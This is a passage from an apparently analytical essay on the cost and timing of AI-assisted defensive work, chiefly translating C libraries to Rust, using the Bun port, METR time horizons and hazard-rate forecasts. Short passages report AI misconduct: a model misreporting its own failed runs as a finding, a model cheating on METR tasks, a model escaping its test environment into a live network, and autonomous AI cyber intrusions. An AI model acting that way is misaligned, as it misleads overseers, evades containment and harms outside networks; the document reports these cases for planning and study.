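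Scarcity affects the hardware and competition parts of the decline much more than the algorithmic part, because a better algorithm needs less computation whatever the computation costs. If the price of computation stopped falling, a planner could still expect roughly the 3-fold decline from algorithms. If the price of computation doubled over a year, the price of a fixed task would fall only 1.5-fold, for a g of 0.4.

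The Great Refactor is too small to cause a shortage itself. At the Bun port's pace, 100 million lines would occupy about 360 agents for a year. But the project would still pay the market price, and it could lose access to the model it had planned around. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (2026), US export controls took Claude Fable, the model behind the port, out of service for a while that summer.

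### From tokens to the cost of a finished job

None of these price indices gives L directly, because a finished job uses many more tokens than the text it leaves behind. A simple model, built here for illustration, is

cost per accepted piece of work = (a + v) / p

where a is the token cost of one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the share of attempts that pass. It assumes that every attempt costs the same and that the check catches every fault. Say an attempt costs $1, an engineer's check costs $5, and half of the attempts pass. Each accepted piece then costs $12. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the cost only drops to $10.20. If the pass rate also rises to 90%, it drops to $5.67. While people do the checking, a better model therefore saves more than a cheaper one.

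Most of the work in the Bun port was overhead. One Claude wrote each piece of code, two looked for faults in it and another applied the fixes. After that there were about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, then days of failing tests. Sumner reports 690 million output tokens, about 1,290 for every line of the original. If a line of code takes around ten tokens, the finished Rust is roughly 1% of what the models wrote, and the rest was reasoning, reviews, fixes and discarded attempts.

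Reading cost more than writing. The agents read 5.9 billion new input tokens and re-read 72 billion from a cache, which providers sell at a discount. Sumner doesn't break down the bill. But if output costs five times as much as new input and cached input a tenth as much, as is usual on Anthropic's price list, the total matches an input price of about $10 per million tokens, and reading made up about four fifths of the total. Long tasks are expensive because an agent re-reads its earlier work at every step, so a session with twice as many steps involves about four times as much reading. Splitting a job into small files reduces this re-reading, and Sumner split this one into 1,448.

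The $165,000 also excludes Sumner's own time, which included three hours planning the port with Claude and most of 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. It excludes the test suite, which the Bun team had already built, and the work done after the merge. In that later work, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review, set up round-the-clock fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs to make it fail) and fixed the 19 regressions.

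Rollout was unusually easy because Anthropic owns Bun and also makes Claude Code, one of the main programs that depend on it. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in mid-June, about six weeks after the port began. Replacing a C library that thousands of unrelated organizations have installed will take longer.

### The Great Refactor's budget a year later

Bradley and Sastry's 2025 budget comes to about $1 a line. The May 2026 Bun port is the best available test of that figure, because few other teams have published the cost of a job this size. The table below, in millions of dollars, regroups Bradley and Sastry's budget and then replaces parts of it with Bun's numbers. The regrouping and both 2026 columns are new calculations.

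| Part of the work | 2025 plan | 2026: Bun's token cost, planned staff | 2026: Bun's token cost and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tokens | 5 | 31 | 31 |
| Engineers who build, run and check the translation | 56 | 56 | 2 |
| Outside security testing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adoption, including grants to maintainers | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Management and administration | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 98 | 124 | 70 |

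The last column assumes one engineer for 11 days per half million lines, or about eight engineer-years in all, at the $280,000 a year that Bradley and Sastry allow for a Rust engineer with benefits and taxes. That is certainly too optimistic, because Sumner created Bun and knew the code, while the Great Refactor's engineers would work on hundreds of libraries that other people wrote. The middle column is probably too pessimistic, because it includes the whole planned team even though AI did most of the checking on Bun. The likely cost per line is therefore between 70 cents and $1.24, and the original estimate of $1 still looks about right.

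Bradley and Sastry expected human review to be the bottleneck and token costs to be negligible. In the Bun port, AI reviewers and an existing test suite replaced most human review, and tokens became a major cost. The port still cost much less than doing the work by hand. At the same pay, the three engineer-years that Sumner estimated for a manual port would cost $840,000, or $1.57 a line.

Comparing the plan's 5 cents with Bun's 31 cents would not give a valid estimate of g, because the 5 cents was a guess, while Bun's figure was measured. Nobody measured the cost of the same job in 2025, when models probably couldn't have done it.

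Once the code works, security testing by outsiders, adoption and administration still cost about $37 million, or 37 cents a line. Nothing in the Bun account suggests that this has become cheaper, and Bun's owner didn't need to persuade volunteer maintainers to accept a new codebase.

In the start-date formula, L is about $31 million if the AI performs as it did on Bun. With prices falling tenfold a year, that is below the $43 million at which waiting becomes worthwhile in the worked example. But L could easily be higher, because AI would first have to write tests for the libraries that lack them. If that doubled the token cost, L would be $62 million and a short wait would be worthwhile.

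### Should anyone translate everything?

The size of L also depends on how much code is worth translating, and there are serious objections to translating all of it.

Engineers have long regarded complete rewrites as a mistake. In the usual case described by The Pragmatic Engineer, a team estimates nine months, the original program keeps gaining features in the meantime, and the rewrite takes two years. Sumner agreed that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, and before trying Claude he had planned to enforce stricter coding rules in Zig instead. A port that takes 11 days mostly avoids the problem because the original hardly changes in that time. However, The Pragmatic Engineer lists conditions for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well the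 port will go. Volunteer-run C libraries often lack the first two.

Another objection is that old code may not need translating. Android changed the language only of its new code, which cut memory-safety flaws from 76% of its vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. That approach works for a company that constantly writes new code, but a small library with one or two maintainers and few changes a year would stay almost entirely in C. Dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers found several memory flaws in it in 2017. The objection therefore justifies leaving out low-risk code and actively developed projects, which would reduce L, but it is much weaker for neglected libraries that face the internet.

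Translation can also introduce new faults. One of Bun's regressions came from a placeholder number that an agent left in the code, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit the limit even though the port had passed every test. Bradley and Sastry concede that tests may not be enough to prove that a translation is equivalent, but they argue that AI systems are better at criticizing work than at producing it, so automatic checks can catch most errors. Bun's port is some evidence for this, because the reviewing agents caught many bugs before the merge and the new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one had. But a regression in an encryption library could do far more harm than one in a developer tool.

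Finally, a cheap translation may not be very safe. Sumner's port of Bun, which cost 31 cents a line, copies the structure of the original closely, so the team can still read and maintain it. Much of its unsafe code is there because Bun still calls C and C++ libraries. Bradley and Sastry want redesigned, idiomatic Rust, which should have less unsafe code but takes more work than a close port and is unfamiliar to maintainers.

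### Choosing low, central and high values

A planner can estimate L from a small trial. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. A trial meant to estimate cost should sample files at random, because a sample of easy files would understate the cost. The planner should record the total cost per accepted file, including failed attempts and AI review. L should exclude work that people will still do.

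For g, the closest match to translation is the cost of completing a task at a fixed standard. Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks don't include programming. Gundlach and colleagues' do, although their software sample has only 19 models, so the middle of their range is a reasonable central value. These three values are judgments based on the evidence above:

| Case | Fall per year | g | Fall per quarter | What it assumes |
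|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3-fold | 1.1 | 24% | Only algorithms improve, and computing power gets no cheaper |
| Central | 7-fold | 1.9 | 39% | The 2024–2025 trend for a fixed benchmark score continues |
| High | 30-fold | 3.4 | 57% | The capability is new and the team moves quickly to the cheapest model |

The tenfold decline in the worked example is a little above the central value. A team that can't change models, for instance because a contract ties it to one provider, should use Zhu's 0.5 or less as its low case.

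The high case is more plausible for the first year than for later ones. If the rate of decline slows linearly on a log scale from Roodman and Bye's 75-fold a year to their 4.7-fold a year two years later, a new capability gets about 37 times cheaper in its first year and another 9 times cheaper in its second. Large automated ports are only a few months old, so the first-year rate could apply to them if their costs follow the same pattern as those of exam questions and chess.

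The project can check its estimate by rerunning the same sample every quarter, each time with the cheapest model that passes its own tests. A drop in cost of less than 25% suggests the low case, and a drop of more than 50% suggests the high case. Prices move in steps, so one quarter without a drop means little, but three in a row would be good evidence that the central value is too high.

Other signs can appear sooner:

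- **Cheap models pass public benchmarks but fail the project's tests.** The published declines then overstate what the project will save.
- **Tokens per accepted file keep rising.** The team may be paying for a higher standard than it needs, or the remaining files may be harder.
- **Providers raise prices or limit access.** This points to scarce computing power and the low case.
- **Engineers spend as many hours checking each file as before.** In that case g may be right and L too large, because the team has counted checking as AI work when people are still doing it.

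## Estimating when AI can do the work, and how fast

Better models affect the start date in two ways. First, they bring forward the feasibility date, τ, when AI can first do the work. Until then, the team has to hire people or wait. After τ, better models also do the same work faster, which can shorten the lead time.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of feasibility comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete at a chosen success rate. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the chance of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures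 the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) reported in January that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the start of 2026 the longest measured task length was about five hours, and the older trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, about half the actual figure.

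These numbers are rough. Most of the human times in the new test suite are estimates, and in the January version METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap of about four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to the AI systems, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes long-run trends that include the 2-to-30-minute range less reliable, but today's best models are far beyond it.

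Unlike most jobs, the tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would get more done in that time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 169 for early December, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so progress is at the fast end of the predicted range.

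A planner can turn the index into a date range by finding the score at which a model first passed a similar job. Claude Fable was used for the Bun port, and Fable 5 scores 162.5. The trend line reached that score in late June 2026, and the prediction interval contained it from early March to mid-September. So even a forecaster who knew the right threshold in advance could have narrowed the date only to about six months. For a job that needs 180 points, extending the same lines gives September 2027, with a range from March 2027 to early 2028. The threshold is hard to know, because no benchmark score corresponds directly to a task like translating an encryption library that has no tests. The planner therefore has to try each new model on a sample of the work and see how the pass rate changes with the score.

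The general index can also be misleading for a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A translation project should use the software score.

### A check against real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the rubric that Epoch applies to its employees, on which 100% means it would be fine to hand over the task. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

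*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

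Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that a planner relying on the capabilities index alone would have missed, because the two roughly tie on it. Epoch's tasks are few and specific to a research group, but they are closer than benchmarks to the judgment-heavy parts of a defensive project, such as choosing which libraries matter.

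METR's own update supports this. It included a task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article attributes the gap to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer and badly when success is vague or slow to confirm. Still, every model was "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it.

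*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. It puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizon. Even a gap a third as large would delay a benchmark-based forecast by about a year at the current pace of progress.

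### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the Great Refactor's planners want to know when AI can translate a typical 10,000-line C library. The calculation below is new, and its inputs are rough.

The planner first needs to estimate how long a human would take to do the largest piece of work that can't usefully be split. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work. The whole Bun port would have taken three engineers a year, far beyond any model's horizon, but Sumner could divide it into 1,448 files and check the result against tests. A library without tests is harder to divide because one agent has to understand how the pieces depend on each other. At about 90 lines an hour, the speed Sumner assumed for engineers, 10,000 lines take 112 hours, which is probably optimistic for engineers who have never seen the code.

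If T is that time, T₀ is today's 50% horizon and d is the doubling time, the feasibility date is

τ = d · log₂(rT / T₀)

The factor r is how many times longer the 50% horizon must be if the project needs a higher success rate. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. That makes r about 5.5 for 80%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending the logistic curve that METR uses through GPT-5's two points gives an r of about 280 for 99%, so GPT-5 would have been that reliable only on tasks of about 30 seconds. With T₀ at 40 hours in December 2026, the dates are:

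| Success rate needed | 50% horizon needed | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 work weeks | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 80% | 15 work weeks | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| 99% | 16 work years | October 2029 | July 2032 |

The date depends far more on the required reliability than on the size of the library. Raising the reliability from 50% to 99% adds two and a half to nearly five years, while a library twice as long adds one doubling time, or 3.6 to 7 months. The 99% row is the least certain because it extends a curve far beyond the data. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in the flat stretch that Fithian found, which may make r too high.

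The right row depends on how well the team can check the results. If a test suite or an equivalence check catches bad translations, a 50% success rate is enough, because the team can discard the failures and try again. Without such a check, the model has to be right almost every time, and for an encryption library even 99% may be too low. Building a good test suite now can therefore bring the feasibility date forward by years.

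Retrying doesn't fix every failure, though. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have raised its success rate from a half to about two thirds, not to the more than 99% expected from seven independent tries at 50%. The remaining libraries would have had to wait for a better model or a person, so in practice libraries become feasible at different dates, with the easy ones first.

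The check also has to be hard to cheat. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). If a model can game a team's tests, the team will put the feasibility date more than a year too early.

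Benchmarks may overstate performance on real libraries. Naam's ratio gives a pessimistic correction. Multiplying the required horizon by 33 adds five doublings, which would move the 80% row to August 2029 or early 2032.

Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the doubling time fell from its current 3.6 months to 1.8, the date in the 99% row would move up to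 the spring of 2028.

### People now or AI later

Until the feasibility date, the team can still hire people. Let H be the cost of doing the work with people now, and L the price of the AI work on the feasibility date. Waiting saves H − L and leaves the code exposed for τ more years, so waiting is better if

H − L > hB·τ

Suppose translating 100 million lines by hand costs $500 million, or $5 a line. With the baseline numbers, L is $100 million and the expected loss is $100 million a year. Waiting saves $400 million, so it is worthwhile only if AI can do the work in less than four years. The exact loss formula, B(1 − e^(−hτ)), raises this limit to about four and a half years. In the table above, hiring people now is better only for the 99% standard with a seven-month doubling time, where AI would take 5.6 years to become capable of the work.

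If human labor is cheaper, the longest worthwhile wait is much shorter. Sumner's estimate for a manual port of Bun was $1.57 a line, compared with 31 cents for the AI. At those rates, translating by hand costs $157 million and using the AI saves $126 million, so the team should wait no more than about 15 months. For code that a model can already translate, τ is zero and there is no reason to do it by hand.

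The two routes probably have different lead times, though this rule assumes they are the same. At the $280,000 a year that Bradley and Sastry allow for a Rust engineer, $500 million pays for about 1,800 engineer-years, or 360 engineers for five years, and a non-profit would struggle to hire that many. If people need five years and AI needs three, the head start from using people shrinks by two years. The condition becomes τ < (H − L)/hB + 2, and the limit in the example rises from four years to six.

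Nobody knows τ, so the planner should use its average rather than its most likely value, because expected losses grow almost in proportion to the delay. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI can do the work in two years and a 30% chance that it takes twenty. The most likely wait is two years, well under the limit, but the average is 7.4 years, so the team should hire people now. This assumes the team has to commit in advance. If it can wait two years and hire people only if AI still can't do the work, waiting looks better.

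### When a later start finishes sooner

Models also get faster at work they can already do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Anthropic released the two models four months apart, which implies that speed doubles about every five months. This estimate comes from one pilot on one task, which measured people's working time rather than calendar time. OpenAI reported a similar speedup in simulated computer-use tests, where GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

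With growth like that, a team that starts later might even finish earlier. The formula from Gottbrath and colleagues shows when this happens. Let N be how long the work would take at today's speed, and a the continuous yearly rate at which speed grows. A team that waits s years and then works with the tools of that date finishes after

s + N·e^(−as)

This has the same form as the start-date problem, with N in place of L/hB and a in place of g. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only for work that would take longer than 1/a today, and the best wait is

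s* = ln(aN) / a

After that wait, the work takes exactly 1/a, whatever its original size, and finishes at (1 + ln(aN))/a. If speed doubles every six months, a is 1.39 and 1/a is 0.72 years, or just under nine months. It is then best to start a three-year job after about a year, and the job ends 1.75 years from now. A six-month job should start at once.

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that a team buys one computer and keeps it until the calculation ends. A team that uses AI can usually change models partway through. If it starts today and always works at the speed of the newest model, it finishes after ln(1 + aN)/a years. For the three-year job that is 1.18 years, about seven months sooner than if it waited the optimal time and then used one model throughout. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if the team is tied to its early choices, for example by a contract, a process that regulators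 have certified, or early output that later models would have to redo. Otherwise the reason to wait is to save money, because a team that starts now buys some of its tokens while they are still expensive.

Review, approval and adoption don't speed up the way AI work does. A project to build pathogen sensors needs a factory, and one to develop a vaccine needs clinical trials. Suppose AI does the first year of a three-year project and the remaining two years are fixed. If the formula is applied to all three years, waiting appears to bring the finish forward by 15 months. Applied only to the AI year, it gives a best wait of less than three months, which saves about two weeks. If the AI part is shorter than nine months, waiting saves nothing.

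The Great Refactor is an extreme case, with almost no reason to wait for faster AI. The AI part of the Bun port took only 11 days, and AI can translate different libraries in parallel.

In projects where the AI part is long, a shorter lead time changes the start-date formula itself. A year's delay then costs less than hB, because the work goes faster afterwards. If N is the AI part of the lead time and the team stays with the model it starts on, the net loss per year of delay is

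hB·(1 − aN·e^(−as))

If a project needs six months of AI work at today's speed, and that speed doubles every six months, starting later shortens the work. In the worked example, the cost of waiting therefore starts at $31 million a year instead of $100 million, and the best wait grows from 4.3 months to about 6.4. The effect is smaller if the team can upgrade to faster AI during the project.

### Differences between fields

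Translation suits current AI unusually well, so its dates are a poor guide to other defenses. Another AI safety researcher compared ten areas of AI research by how soon each might progress ten times faster with AI's help. The researcher scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, weighted by importance. Most of the weight went to how clearly a researcher can tell success from failure and whether labor or computing power limits progress.

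The five areas that mainly improve AI capabilities averaged 6.5, and the five safety areas averaged 5.2. Software that helps models act as agents scored highest, at 7.4, followed by more efficient training, at 7.1. The two highest-scoring safety areas were tests for dangerous capabilities, at 5.9, and methods for controlling untrustworthy models, at 5.8. Alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make AI pursue intended goals, came last, at 4.0. The field is extremely short of labor, which AI could supply, but it scored only 1.4 for clear feedback, compared with 9.1 for efficient training.

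This forecast covers the order but not the dates. The researcher spent about a week on it, chose the weights by judgment, and took some of the scores from AI models. One prediction already looks doubtful. The researcher ranked dangerous-capability tests as the safety area most open to a speedup, but METR's staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed for them in 2026. This is probably because AI can write and run such tests long before it can decide what is worth testing.

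The ranking still helps sort the parts of a defensive project. For work that resembles efficient training, with a clear target and a quick check, a planner can use the 50% row of the date table. Translating a well-tested library, fuzzing, and writing DNA-screening software mostly fit that description. Deciding which DNA sequences are dangerous, or whether a safety argument for an AI system holds, is closer to alignment theory. For such work, a planner should assume a feasibility date years later and put people on it now.

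## Estimating when the threat will arrive

The worked example sets the hazard rate at 5% a year without supporting evidence. A planner can look for evidence in records of past incidents, expert forecasts that give dates, and tests of what attackers' AI can already do. But some threats are already causing losses, so they have no arrival date left to estimate.

### Losses that have already begun

Attackers already exploit flaws in C code, so part of the harm that the Great Refactor would prevent is happening now. For that part, the planner needs a yearly loss but no arrival date. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models the total loss over a period as a sum over attacks, each of which succeeds with some probability and then costs a random amount. The average yearly loss is the number of attacks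 per year, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per successful attack. For example, if attackers try 1,000 times a year and succeed 2% of the time (both invented numbers), and each success causes $4.8 million of damage (Bradley and Sastry's average), the loss is $96 million a year. This yearly loss replaces hB in the start-date formula.

A planner who faces both ordinary breaches and a possible catastrophe adds the expected yearly losses from each. If breaches cost $50 million a year on top of the worked example's $100 million, the best wait falls from 4.3 months to 2.2.

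Breach records and insurance claims can show how large an ongoing loss is and whether it is growing. A single large event leaves no such records until after it happens, when it is too late to defend against it.

### Counting past incidents

If an event has happened n times in T years, the simplest estimate of its hazard rate is n/T. Bradley and Sastry name three software disasters that each cost billions of dollars: Slammer in 2003, Heartbleed in 2014 and WannaCry in 2017. Three events in the 24 years since Slammer give a hazard rate of 12.5% a year. But Slammer and WannaCry spread through flaws in Microsoft's own products, which the Great Refactor would not translate. Only Heartbleed was a flaw in open-source C code, and one event in 24 years gives about 4% a year.

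That is close to the worked example's 5%, but one event is very little evidence, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 23% a year. Across that range, with the other inputs unchanged, the best start date could be anywhere from today to two years from now.

If an event has not happened in T years of records, the upper end of the interval for its annual hazard is about 3/T. For example, nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. If the record covers 50 years, the hazard could still be as high as 6% a year, which is too loose a limit to be useful for planning.

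Recent AI incidents are more frequent but harder to classify. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, lists three intrusions that AI largely carried out by itself. The first was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in the fall of 2025. In the second, in July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. In the third, in August, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly attacked several government organizations in an Asian country. The July intrusion was an accident during testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident during the institute's own testing as one of several across the sector.

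Excluding the accidents, there were two hostile campaigns in a little over a year, or roughly two a year. Neither is known to have done damage on the scale of Heartbleed, so they count as attempts. If one attempt in 40 led to a $2 billion loss, the hazard would be 5% a year, but the one-in-40 figure is a guess.

Attacks also come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a new flaw. In one of Callegaro and colleagues' simulations, the background rate is 27 attacks per period and the average rate is 67.5, so earlier attacks trigger 60% of the total. Only the average rate matters when losses accrue steadily, but a planner modeling a single arrival should count bursts rather than attacks, because the defense can't be ready before a burst ends.

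### Converting a dated forecast

Experts usually express forecasts as the chance that something happens by a certain date. The hazard rate is the probability density of the arrival date (how fast that chance is growing) divided by the probability that the event has not yet happened. Suppose a forecast gives the threat a 10% chance of arriving within a year and adds ten points every year after that:

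| Years from now | Chance that the threat has arrived | Density per year | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | 50% |

The density stays the same while the hazard grows fivefold, because the same ten percentage points are a growing share of the remaining probability. A team that fixes its whole plan today should multiply B by the density on the date when the defense will be ready, which gives the exact expected loss from finishing slightly later. A team that reconsiders in three years, with no attack by then, should use the hazard for that year. The two numbers are nearly equal while the cumulative probability of arrival is small.

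Most forecasts give only one or two dates. If the chance of arrival is P₁ by time t₁ and P₂ by time t₂, the average hazard between them is

ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

Forecasts of a catastrophic loss of control over AI imply very different annual risks, partly because they cover different periods. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) collects several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of very fast progress. That is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39, which averages to a hazard rate of 92% a year. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, or about 0.4% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years.

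The two averages differ 250-fold, but the forecasts assume different conditions. The first applies only once AI has fully automated software engineering, and only if nobody slows down. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, which a planner can't convert into a yearly rate without a date.

Even a dated forecast can mislead if the planner spreads it evenly. In Gan's version of the 75% scenario, the hazard rises from 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. (A hazard can exceed 100%. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month is about 70%.)

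Forecasters may also have assumed that someone will build the defense. In the start-date formula, h is the hazard without the defense, so a planner who takes h from such a forecast will set it too low and start too late.

### Testing what attackers' AI can do

When a threat depends on a new capability, test results can be used to estimate when it will arrive, before any incidents occur. The best public evidence is in cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the same kind of time horizon as METR, but for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. AISI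 warns that these results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how it would perform against defended systems.

Past data support the warning. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The Last Ones, one of AISI's *cyber ranges* (simulated networks for models to attack), is a 32-step corporate break-in that would take an expert about 20 hours. That is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. With a doubling every 4.7 months, a planner would have expected a model to complete it in early 2028. Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

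The forecast date was nearly two years too late, for reasons that apply to most attacks. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model for cyber tasks when it came out. AISI limited each of the short tasks to 2.5 million tokens but allowed up to 100 million on the range. The 80% standard was also too strict, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

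AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50 in computation. It also lists the caveats: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

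Companies also publish their own thresholds. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to meet this standard, according to OODA Loop. The security company Irregular tested the same model, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor. The two findings may differ only because OpenAI and Irregular define "hardened" differently, but a planner has to choose one definition before estimating when the threat will arrive. Many volunteer-run C libraries are unhardened by either definition.

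### From a capability date to a hazard rate

The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can block at least some misuse. Once an open-weight model of similar strength comes out, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay between the two at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If OpenAI had the capability by September 2026, attackers could have an unguarded equivalent between January and April 2027.

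An earlier case partly confirms the delay. Adding 4 to 7 months to the first completion of The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, gives August to November 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, covers a Chinese model due for open release in late July. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack but averaged only 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies judged it able to attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access. So the capability spread within about three months, sooner than the rule suggests, though in a less reliable form.

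The planner then needs to estimate the annual hazard before and after attackers get the capability. Suppose it is 5% before and 20% after, and the probability that attackers have the capability and use it rises linearly from zero today to one in two years. The hazard is then 12.5% after one year and 20% after two, an average of one doubling a year. If attackers are instead ready by April, the hazard reaches 20% almost at once, hB is $400 million a year, and the team in the worked example should start now.

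The 20% is the weak point. AISI measures what a model can do, but nobody measures how many more disasters that capability causes. Test ranges have no active defenders, and most people with the capability won't use it to attack anyone.

### Biology

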